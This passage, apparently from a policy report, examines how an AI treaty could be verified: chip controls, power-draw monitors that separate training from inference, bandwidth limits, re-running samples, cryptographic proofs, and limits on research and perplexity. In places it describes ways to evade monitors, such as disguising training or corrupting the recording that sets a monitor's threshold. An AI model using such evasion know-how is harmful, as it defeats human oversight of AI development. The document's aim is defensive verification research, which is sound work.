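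A firmware update could add some controls, since the H100 already has the necessary keys. But owners can refuse to install the update, and Rahman notes that licences and fixed pods don't exist on current hardware. Retrofitting therefore depends on inspectors finding the chips and getting access to them, so it is least effective on hidden chips.

The old stock matters less for frontier training over time, because chips wear out and training needs thousands of them working together. It matters for longer for inference, because a few dozen old H100s with spare parts could run a downloaded model for years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that because inference needs so few chips, checks on chip use give high confidence only if they cover virtually every relevant cluster.

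### Tampering and security flaws

A government that signs the treaty will physically possess its chips, and may have laboratories that can open them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such a laboratory could alter the circuits of individual chips but not of thousands, so the protection depends on how many chips a violator needs. Suppose a laboratory could unlock one chip a day. After sixteen days it would have enough for two servers running an existing model, but it would need 27 years to unlock 10,000 for a frontier training run.

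An attack that works on every chip would remove that protection. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from SGX, a protected area inside Intel's processors, or disturbed its calculations. The H100's security features protect cloud customers but don't defend the chip against physical attack. Petrie's small security blocks may have too little room for defences against voltage changes and power measurements. A state that builds chips could also insert a back door during design or manufacture.

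*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore recommends making tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, rather than impossible. Inspectors could open a random sample of chips and look for damage. This should work reasonably well in declared data centres, but not in hidden ones, where nobody will inspect the chips.

### Surveillance, sovereignty and gaming cards

Critics of location checks also object that the checks would allow surveillance and that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies to the first objection that the software would reveal a chip's approximate region and nothing about its models or data, and that operators already collect more sensitive information. That is true of timed checks, but it supports the second objection. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*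 argues that a location reveals little without context, because a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

Mechanisms that would give a treaty body more information are also more intrusive. Usage reports could expose commercial secrets, and whoever controls licences could shut down another country's data centres. The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely when it can't verify compliance, a power the IAEA has never had over reactors. In effect, this would give the United States and China this power. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several governments. If each renewal required unanimous approval, any one government could cause a shutdown by refusing. With majority voting, a country could lose its computing power over its own objection.

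None of these mechanisms would do much to control consumer hardware. The MIRI draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, but gaming cards lack the large HBM that would identify one. Sales of non-AI chips within and between member states would remain unrestricted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that lowering metering thresholds far enough to catch small AI systems would disrupt much ordinary academic and business computing. Someone running a 32-billion-parameter student model on a gaming card would therefore need no licence and send no usage reports.

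## Can inspectors tell training from inference?

Meters and licences built into chips are years away, so at first inspectors would have to work out from outside what a declared data centre is doing. The MIRI draft bans large training runs but not inference, and a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a banned run in three hours and serve customers for the rest of the week. Inspectors would have to distinguish two uses of the same chips, whereas arms control inspectors have mostly looked for forbidden objects and materials.

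### Chemical plants and reactors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Once inspectors reach the country, the host has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. No member used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years.

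A 108-hour delay matters less in a chemical weapons inspection, because inspectors can take samples, and traces of a nerve agent can stay in pipes and soil long after production stops. A training run leaves only files, which an operator can copy elsewhere and delete. In 108 hours, 10,000 H100s could complete almost four runs of 10^24 FLOP, and they could be running inference by the time inspectors enter. A challenge inspection can expose an undeclared cluster, but it is a poor way to find out whether the cluster was recently used for training.

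Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the MIRI draft requires the Executive Council to approve them, and the council's decisions to act need consensus. On a plain reading, the United States or China could block any inspection of its own sites, which no member of that convention can do alone.

Between visits to nuclear sites, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that somebody opened a container, and a camera records anyone who moves fuel. Both would also detect hardware changes in a data centre. An intact seal on a rack would show that nobody had removed a chip, and one on an empty network socket would show that nobody had plugged a cable back in. But an operator can switch from inference to training without touching any hardware, so neither seals nor cameras would detect the change.

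Resident inspectors could learn more if they were allowed to look at the software. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and chip data. The article argues that governments could robustly verify limits on AI development this way without waiting for new technology. That is plausible for a large project, because many employees would have to help hide it. It is less convincing for a run that takes a few hours, because the inspectors would depend on monitoring systems that the company operates. Each government would also have to let its rival's officials read its own companies' most valuable secrets.

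### Article VII and the off switch

Article VII of the MIRI draft requires states to accept continuous on-site verification of their declared clusters. The Coalition Technical Body chooses the methods, which can include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-running the operator's declared work. The body may also restrict how chips operate, for instance by limiting the bandwidth between them, if that makes training easier to tell from inference.

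If these methods can't give sufficient assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This is the easiest rule in the draft to verify, since a chip without power can't train anything. It also puts the burden of any uncertainty on the operator rather than the inspectorate. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says the technical tools aren't ready, so a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. They could reopen once the tools improved.

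A shutdown of that size would interrupt services that millions of people use, so inspectors would face pressure to accept weak evidence. The treaty as written also seems to let an Executive Council member veto a decision to switch off that member's own chips.

Inspectors at a running data centre would have three things to establish:

- whether the chips are doing inference,
- whether they are running a permitted model, and
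- whether the task is permitted.

A method that settles one of these may be no help with the others. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, likewise treats "only inference" and the identity of the model as separate claims for an operator to prove.

### Power and network traffic

Training repeats the same cycle of calculating and exchanging gradients thousands of times, so the chips' power draw and the traffic between them tend to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Inference has a different pattern, because reading a prompt uses the arithmetic units much more heavily than writing an answer does. An inspector can measure these differences with a sensor on a chip's power cable, without trusting the operator's software.

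The obvious approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of training and inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two attempts from earlier that year. Gargiulo and Kulp measured supply current and identified training with 97% accuracy on model families their classifier had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip, using readings from the chips themselves.

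These classifiers did worse when the researchers disguised the training. Most disguises failed, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only 43% of one kind it had not been trained on. Gargiulo and Kulp's detected between 48% and 88% of a similar kind, although a second test restored detection to at least 98%. The operator has a lasting advantage because it controls the software and can change how its training looks. It can also experiment in private until a disguise works, while the designers can prepare the classifier only for disguises they anticipate. MIRI's earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assumes that inspectors will face a well-resourced state trying to subvert their checks.

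Kimpson therefore reversed the test so that inspectors record the operator's declared work and the monitor flags anything that looks different. The monitor needs no examples of cheating. To evade it, an operator would have to make undeclared work look like a particular declared job, which is harder than making training look like something else.

The experiment recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from a single Nvidia H200 running a small language model. An algorithm learned the patterns of permitted work (reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle), then scored each five-second window by how unusual it was. The threshold for flagging a window was set at 0.629, the score that only 5% of windows in a second set of permitted recordings exceeded. Ordinary training, and training that shared the chip with inference, scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training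 windows under each of five kinds of disguise.

Kimpson also ran the monitor on a full day of recordings in which bursts of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, interrupted declared inference. It detected all 188 bursts that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

The same monitor can fail without anyone noticing. In one trial, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings that taught the algorithm what was normal but kept it in the ones that set the threshold. Idle time then looked very unusual, which raised the threshold to 0.786, above every kind of training. The monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarms. Inspectors could discover this failure by running some training themselves, because the broken monitor flagged only 0.17% of it.

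Deliberate tampering is harder to discover. If an operator trains a model while inspectors are making the recordings that set the monitor's threshold, even 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of recording can hide the best-disguised training later. The monitor still flags ordinary training, so it passes the inspectors' test. Inspectors would have to control the recording session closely enough to know that the chip was doing only the declared work. Warhead inspectors similarly have to establish that a template is genuine before they compare a weapon with it.

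The check would need much more development before inspectors could use it in a data centre. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, about 1/4,000 as many as DeepSeek-V3. A commercial site serves many models under changing loads, and inspectors would have to record every kind of declared work. They would also have to repeat the recordings, because an exploratory version of the check, based on a few minutes of recordings from one day, flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

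False alarms would also increase with the number of chips. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 an hour, though one alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. A sensor that covered many chips would reduce the number, but Kimpson didn't test such a sensor.

An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared non-AI computing, and it flagged training runs that discarded every update. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as the IAEA treats an anomaly, as a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

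### Making training slow

If inspectors can make training impractical, they don't have to recognise it. Racks in an AI data centre usually share a fast internal network, which training uses heavily, and a separate network that carries requests and answers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests unplugging the cables between racks, limiting the remaining bandwidth, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes and re-running outputs.

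Suppose inspectors limited each rack's external bandwidth to 10 megabytes per second, a hundredth of the limit once proposed for groups of chips. A rack of 72 chips generating text at the rate DeepSeek reported would send about half a megabyte per second, so the limit would hardly affect an ordinary chatbot. But each exchange of gradients for a trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits per number, would take 28 hours, which is far too slow for conventional training.

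Low-communication training would slow down less. If the same model's update were compressed 146-fold from 32-bit numbers, as in Covenant-72B, it would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send. If the racks exchanged updates every 30 steps, and those 30 steps took five minutes in total, training would be about ten times slower. Nobody has shown that such methods still work well across the thousands of racks in a frontier data centre, so the real slowdown could be much larger.

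The limit would also interfere with some legitimate uses. A high-definition video stream needs about 0.6 megabytes per second, so sixteen people watching generated video would use up a rack's allowance. AI agents that watch a screen need the same bandwidth for incoming video.

Wiping a rack's memory and then reloading only approved files would stop the rack from building up changes to a model between exchanges. In an initial test by Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Moving the storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to around 43 minutes, which is still far too slow for a wipe every few minutes.

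*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that no prototype had reached the necessary thresholds, but argues that any one of several measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around them, unless AI greatly accelerated the research. A site restricted to inference could still use its models for that research.

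### Re-running a sample

An operator could instead keep a log of everything its chips do, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of the logged work. To hide training behind false entries, the operator would have to fill part of the log with answers that its chips never computed. Inspectors who reran one of those entries with the same model and input would get a different result.

If a fraction f of the logged work is false and inspectors check n entries of equal size, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

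chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false work, not the size of the data centre. The table assumes a site with 100,000 H100s running for a year at MIRI's usual speed, and inspectors who want a 95% chance of catching the violation.

| Hidden run | Share of the site's yearly computing | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.2% | about 90 |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 0.032% | about 9,400 |
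| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 0.0032% | about 94,000 |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 0.00005% | about 5.8 million |

Each check can be as small as one answer, so 94,000 checks take little computing. Sampling can therefore detect runs too small to distinguish from the auditing error in a company's published disclosures, provided the operator has to account for those runs in the log.

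For a long time, rounding made it difficult to compare two runs exactly. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model performs billions of such additions, so two runs of the same computation can give slightly different results. If inspectors accept small differences, an operator has some room to cheat.

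*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inspectors can reproduce inference on Nvidia chips exactly if the operator records details such as the type of chip, the software and how many requests it processed together. The operator doesn't have to slow its service, but it must avoid one class of operation whose order varies unpredictably. Inspectors could rerun the calculations on ordinary processors. The study estimates that tens to hundreds of these processors, running continuously, would give strong statistical assurance however much the data centre produces. Exact reproduction also makes rounding errors useful as evidence, because they help to identify the hardware and software that produced an answer.

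Re-running logged work checks only what is in the log. Inference often leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so the chip could do other, unlogged work even if every log entry were accurate. Power readings limit how much computing could be hidden this way, and Kimpson cites an earlier study, written with two colleagues, in which re-running the declared work greatly tightened that limit.

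The two sides would also have to agree on who owns the machine that repeats the work. If the inspectors own it, they can see exactly which program it runs, but the operator has to hand over its model and its customers' conversations. Physical isolation could slow any leak. If it limited outgoing data to one kilobit per second, sending out a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight would take 250 years, though a page describing a new training method would still take only about half a minute.

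If the operator owns the machine, the operator's secrets are safer, but the inspectors see only digital fingerprints of the inputs and outputs. They can confirm that the same program gave the same result, but they can't tell whether that program was training a model.

Reuter and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2026, called compartmentalisation. The operator fixes the weights and code in advance, then must show that all of its traffic divides into independent jobs, each limited to a small amount of input, output and computing. Ordinary inference fits easily within these limits, since a million tokens of input are only about 2 megabytes. One of the researchers calculates that reproducing a training run on a trillion tokens as one such job would exceed the data and computing limits by a factor of a million or more.

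A developer could try to divide training into small jobs too, but each job would need the results of the one before. For a model of Kimi K3's size, the weights and other data needed to resume training take up 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times the size of the input for a long conversation. The difference is smaller for low-rank adaptation, because only the add-on has to pass from job to job. An add-on with 50 million numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 100 megabytes, or 50 times the size of that input. The limits could therefore be fairly loose and still prevent pre-training, but they would need to be strict to prevent small modifications.

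### Cryptographic proof

An operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show which model produced an answer without revealing the model. The operator first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights but keeps them secret. For each answer that inspectors challenge, the operator then proves that the committed model generated it. Inspectors can check the proof without access to the weights or the data centre.

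Until recently, verifying inference took far too much computing. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at institutions including EPFL and MIT. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference on average, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

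The test used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active. One H100 generated proofs for about 110 tokens per second. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes and has to be repeated only after about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.

A commercial service could not do the computing needed to prove every answer, but inspectors need only a sample. Even if proving an answer takes 94 times the normal computing, proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to a site's total. The 9,400 checks needed to look for a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take one 24-thread machine about two days.

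Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They would be most useful for showing that a site is running a permitted model, because inspectors could compare the model's commitment with a list of approved commitments. Like re-running, they can't account for work that the operator leaves out of the log.

The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the working code might not match exactly. An error in the program that checks proofs could let a false one through, and an error in the program that creates them might leak information about the model.

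### Inference that feeds training

The label "inference only" is ambiguous because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate the model's attempts. If this takes 70% of the chip time, as in the earlier estimate, a developer could do it openly and leave only 30,000 of R1-Zero's 100,000 chip-hours for a hidden cluster. A hundred undeclared H100s would then finish the remaining work in under two weeks, instead of the six weeks needed for the whole run.

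Checking the model closes much of this gap. The hidden cluster keeps changing the weights, and the generators need new copies every few steps for the training to work well. Their weights would soon stop matching any approved file, and a re-run or a proof based on the approved file would show the mismatch. The bandwidth limit would also slow the run, since sending V3's weights to a rack at 10 megabytes per second would take almost 19 hours.

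Generating synthetic data passes both tests, because the model doesn't change. In the earlier example of a 100,000-chip data centre, all 16 trillion tokens a day would be inference from a permitted model. The 2% worth keeping would be about 1.3 terabytes of text, which somebody could carry to another site on a portable drive. Bandwidth limits loose enough to allow customers' answers would also allow this text, so inspectors would have to track where the outputs went.

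Generating synthetic data is one forbidden task that a permitted model can do. The model could also be used to design better training algorithms or plan a cyberattack. Re-running the session would confirm that the answers were authentic, regardless of their subject. To judge the purpose, someone has to read the conversation or trust the operator's description of it, and many customers have good reasons to object to both.

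Random sampling would work poorly for this anyway. The 10 million tokens of guidance in the earlier pathogen example would be about one part in 1.6 million of that data centre's daily output. Inspectors would have to read nearly 5 million excerpts a day for a 95% chance of seeing any of it. Automated filters could read everything, but then the treaty would depend on how well the filters worked and who was allowed to see the results.

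### Should inference come first?

Plan A recommends verifying inference-only data centres first and adding verified training later. This order is appealing because inspectors can compare every inference job with a short list of approved models and programs, and the models are not supposed to change. A comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* supports the same order, with audits of finished models until inspectors can verify the training itself.

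In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warned on 1 December against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into verifying that chips run only inference. Lui doesn't consider this approach useless or recommend rushing into training verification. Lui notes that inference-only checks could support a coordinated global pause on training, while verified training would be harder to achieve but would let some training continue.

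Inspectors would find it much harder to repeat a step of training than to repeat an answer. They can repeat an answer with the approved model and at most a few megabytes of input. Repeating a training step requires the exact state of the model just before it, which for V3 comes to 10.7 terabytes with common training software. Inspectors also have to establish that the saved states form an unbroken sequence, because otherwise the operator could have trained the model further in between.

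If inspectors could verify only inference, a treaty would have to forbid all training at monitored sites, including work that almost everyone wants. Developers couldn't retrain an approved model to fix a dangerous flaw, and hospitals couldn't adapt one to new medical data. The MIRI draft permits monitored training of up to 10^24 FLOP, so inference-only checks couldn't enforce it as written. These checks are technically easier, but governments might find a complete halt to training harder to accept than a limit.

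The approach also assumes that models stay fixed while people use them. If developers start selling models that keep learning from their users, serving customers will change the weights. The MIRI draft would count that as training, and an inference-only site couldn't offer such a model.

It is uncertain how long the wait for verified training would last. Harack (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would require major investment. Both kinds of check also depend on finding the chips, as Lifland argues.

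States could avoid much of the conflict by keeping training and inference at separate sites. Most data centres would do only inference, under sampling and bandwidth limits, while a few would be licensed to train. Those few could have the resident inspectors that the MIRI draft already requires for larger runs. A few sites would be enough, since 10,000 H100s could complete about 300 of the largest legal training runs in a year.

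## What do treaty drafts rely on where chips give no hold?

Even perfect monitoring of a data centre can't stop somebody elsewhere from working out how to train the same model on far fewer chips, and it can't recover a model file that has already left the site. Treaty drafts deal with these problems mainly through rules on what researchers may work on, what developers may publish and whom they may serve.

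### Restricting research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would make AI much more capable or harder to monitor. If algorithms kept improving at historical rates, the chip limits would become largely ineffective within about three years. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, such as a method that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because inspectors might get little warning. Approaches outside deep learning might need far less computing still, and the agreement would fail if one of them succeeded.

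The article covers research into better training methods for general-purpose models, distributed training that would let developers avoid monitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. A Research Controls division would label each restricted topic either "controlled", which states must monitor, or "prohibited". States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

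The wording is weakest on inference. The article lists training methods and hardware, while the commentary by Scher and colleagues adds the algorithms used in inference. Elsewhere they acknowledge that a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at some critical task, and they want the treaty's technical staff to watch for this. A state could argue that research on prompting is legal because it doesn't change a model's weights. People could then keep improving the performance of models that anyone can already download.

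The main legal precedent is American nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher discovers it by accident, unless the government decides to release it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The Research Controls division would define what is restricted in AI much as the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US agency, does for nuclear secrets.

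The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Restricting AI research would raise the same question for many more people. There would also be fewer secrets to protect, because AI researchers have published their methods for decades, whereas nuclear secrecy began inside a government project. A ban on further research would not remove what is already public, such as how Covenant-72B's developers trained a model over the internet.

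Scher and colleagues also cite American controls on cryptography, which the government treated as a military export until 1996. This is a closer match, because universities and companies already had the knowledge, but less encouraging. The controls hindered commercial use for years but failed to contain the RSA algorithm.

### Who would enforce the research ban?

Article IX requires each state to set up an agency to advise researchers on the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects come close to what the rules forbid. Article X voids confidentiality agreements that would silence whistleblowers, and requires states to offer them asylum.

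This is plausible for large companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. The wider field is much harder to follow, because about 70,000 people attend the top conferences and millions know the basics. States could also pay researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did from 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

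Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. But a group that can't publish, recruit openly or raise money will usually make slower progress. Inspectors can also check declared training runs for unapproved methods, which would suggest that somebody has done forbidden research. So the ban could probably slow the field a great deal, but it couldn't guarantee that nobody finds a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power.

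### Plan A's case for openness

Plan A would also slow algorithmic progress, but it would make new ideas public. An online commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan warned that someone might then publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and to station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories.

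One of the plan's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and developers' arguments that their systems are safe. The author was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and could limit that harm. Another participant pointed out that if both governments watched every laboratory, both would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could then use it in secret.

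The disagreement is partly about how many discoveries would work on a few chips. A participant who sided with Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Publishing those improvements mostly helps the owners of large clusters, which inspectors would be watching. Publishing the other 10% could do serious harm, because nobody can withdraw a method or a model once it is published. For those discoveries, secrecy is safer against small groups, though it does little to stop the two governments from cheating.

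A participant in the discussion also suggested restricting the supply of chips heavily and letting research continue. Researchers need chips for experiments, so scarcity would slow them down without anyone policing what they say to each other. The participant guessed that this could often gain 15 to 30 years. It would also reduce the supply of AI services far more than the MIRI draft does.

### Protecting weights from theft

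The fifteen articles of the MIRI draft set no security standard for model weights. This matters less for new models, because the limit of 10^24 FLOP would keep most of them weaker than models that anyone can already download. But the draft leaves the strongest closed models in service, and their weights could still be stolen. It also requires developers to hand over saved copies of monitored models on request, which gives thieves another place to steal them from. A state that leaves the agreement must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, but the withdrawal article doesn't mention its model files. Plan A is much stricter and would keep new weights in guarded buildings.

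Once somebody has stolen a model, better security can protect only the models the thief doesn't yet have. While developers are racing, that protection is still worth a lot, because a stolen model falls behind within months. Under a halt on training, a stolen model could remain one of the best in the world for as long as the treaty lasted. A treaty that stops training therefore needs strong security from its first day, and arguably earlier, since thieves would know that the models were about to become more valuable.

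### Limits on open release

The MIRI draft has no general ban on publishing weights. As an early step, its drafters suggest that the United States and China agree on standards for open-weight models, including tests for risks such as helping people make biological weapons. Such a standard can prevent harm only if developers apply it before they publish the weights.

After a model is published, a government can order a site such as Hugging Face to remove the files. This would deter casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on. Release rules can still stop companies from publishing improved versions, which is worth doing because a modest amount of further training can greatly improve a model, as R1-Zero showed. Small modifications are harder to contain, because a low-rank add-on of about 100 megabytes can easily be sent privately, and the recipient needs only the public base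 model to use it.

### Rules on access and cloud computing

Scher and colleagues suggest that members could, if necessary, bar non-member states from using models over the internet and from renting AI chips. Anyone who obtains a model's weights no longer needs an account with the developer, so the first measure doesn't stop them. But many people with a copy still need to rent chips, and a cloud company can refuse them.

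Suppose cloud companies had to identify their customers and report anyone renting more than sixteen H100s. They would notice a customer renting the 430 or so chips in the earlier example of reading messages from 100 million people, but not someone running the same model on two servers in an office. Cloud rules can therefore limit large-scale use after a leak, but only by people without their own hardware, and only if cloud companies in other countries follow the same rules.

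### Why the agreement would have to come early

Because these measures are so much weaker after a leak, Scher and colleagues argue that states must act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to use. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If governments wait until the danger is obvious, the model will already exist, and they will have to control inference as well as training.

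Monitoring inference would be much more intrusive, because inspectors would need to know what people ask a model to do, as well as whether the chips are training one. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how thorough this monitoring is, or whether it would still work on more capable models. They would also want controls on inference for any AI that can automate much of AI research, because it could find better algorithms that make up for limits on hardware.

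The draft lets existing models stay in use. Scher and colleagues' reason was that, as of August 2025, these models didn't obviously seem capable enough for their use to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence.

That premise is much weaker in December 2026. In November the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers slowed down substantially. It relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, who attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute. Such efficiency gains weaken chip limits. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist,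 Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that developers could produce a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone, using the pre-trained models they already have. That system could then most likely build even more capable ones.

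Much of this is forecasting, and an estimate for one company doesn't show that AI can run a research programme by itself. But the draft's approach depends on AI being unable to contribute much to research, and it is now hard to be confident of that. Scher and colleagues' reasoning implies that an agreement signed today would need some control over how people use the strongest existing models. The need would be most urgent inside the companies that develop them.

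AI systems that do research would also undermine Article IX, which relies on interviews, employment records and whistleblowers. At the speeds assumed earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could run more than nine million conversations at once with a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. If a more capable model of that size existed, and it took a thousand copies to do the work of one human researcher, the data centre would still provide the equivalent of about 9,400 researchers. That is almost twice as many as Scher and colleagues count at the leading companies. A government could run this project with a small staff, so few people would be able to report it.

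Detailed logs of computing jobs would help at declared sites, because inspectors could see which AI agents were working on research, but no such log exists for a downloaded model. In early December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models, so any ability to speed up AI research may not stay inside the leading companies for long.

### Software overhang

A treaty that limited training runs but not research would let a "software overhang" build up, a stock of better methods that developers had discovered but not yet used. Research has historically made training three to six times more efficient each year. If that continued during a two-year pause in large runs, the first run of 10^26 FLOP afterwards would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^26 to 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP using the methods available when the pause began. The real jump would probably be smaller, because researchers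 need large runs to find out whether some ideas work.

Rivals could steal these methods, as Lifland warned. Larsen and colleagues add that a company that broke the rules, or waited for the pause to end, could catch up quickly to something close to the original trend.

Most ways of slowing AI have a similar problem. Companies that move chips from research to serving customers can move them back, and companies that delay releases accumulate more capable unreleased models. Larsen and colleagues argue that this makes a delay harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Governments could also lift the limits gradually, or never lift them. The overhang is therefore a good reason to restrict research along with training, as Article VIII does, rather than to leave training unrestricted.

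### A limit on how well models predict text

The limit on pre-training loss that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed would avoid some of the trouble with compute thresholds. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and recommends perplexity as a shared measure. For a test text of T tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ T) × Σ ln q(y)

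where q(y) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. This is the same quantity as pre-training loss, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reprints the central passage of the proposal. There, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. For comparison, GPT-4o's was about 0.90. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable. Developers would have to reach milestones before crossing a limit, and his example is finding a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

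But companies divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim objects that this distorts any simple comparison. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test for all the leading companies.

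They are more worried about deliberate cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, even though the model might be very capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but a company could use subtler ones, such as training on data that hides some of the model's ability. To catch those, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see what it could do. Some cases would be unclear even then, for instance if a company had a legitimate reason to train its models to predict several tokens at once.

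### Gains that perplexity doesn't measure

Post-training could still improve under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much this matters from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. That is 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

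If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would cut the pace of progress roughly in half at best. Ivanov isn't sure it would, particularly if companies facing a limit put all their effort into post-training. OpenAI's record suggests that progress under a limit could be faster. Its o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pre-training loss, and came out about eleven months later. That pace is more than three times the yearly rate Ivanov found, although the invention of reasoning models may have been an unusually large step.

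Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. By those figures, a limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would hardly have affected the company until late 2025. Changes in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may explain some of this pattern, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that it is partly a measurement error. But pre-training has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict OpenAI more now than it would have in those years.

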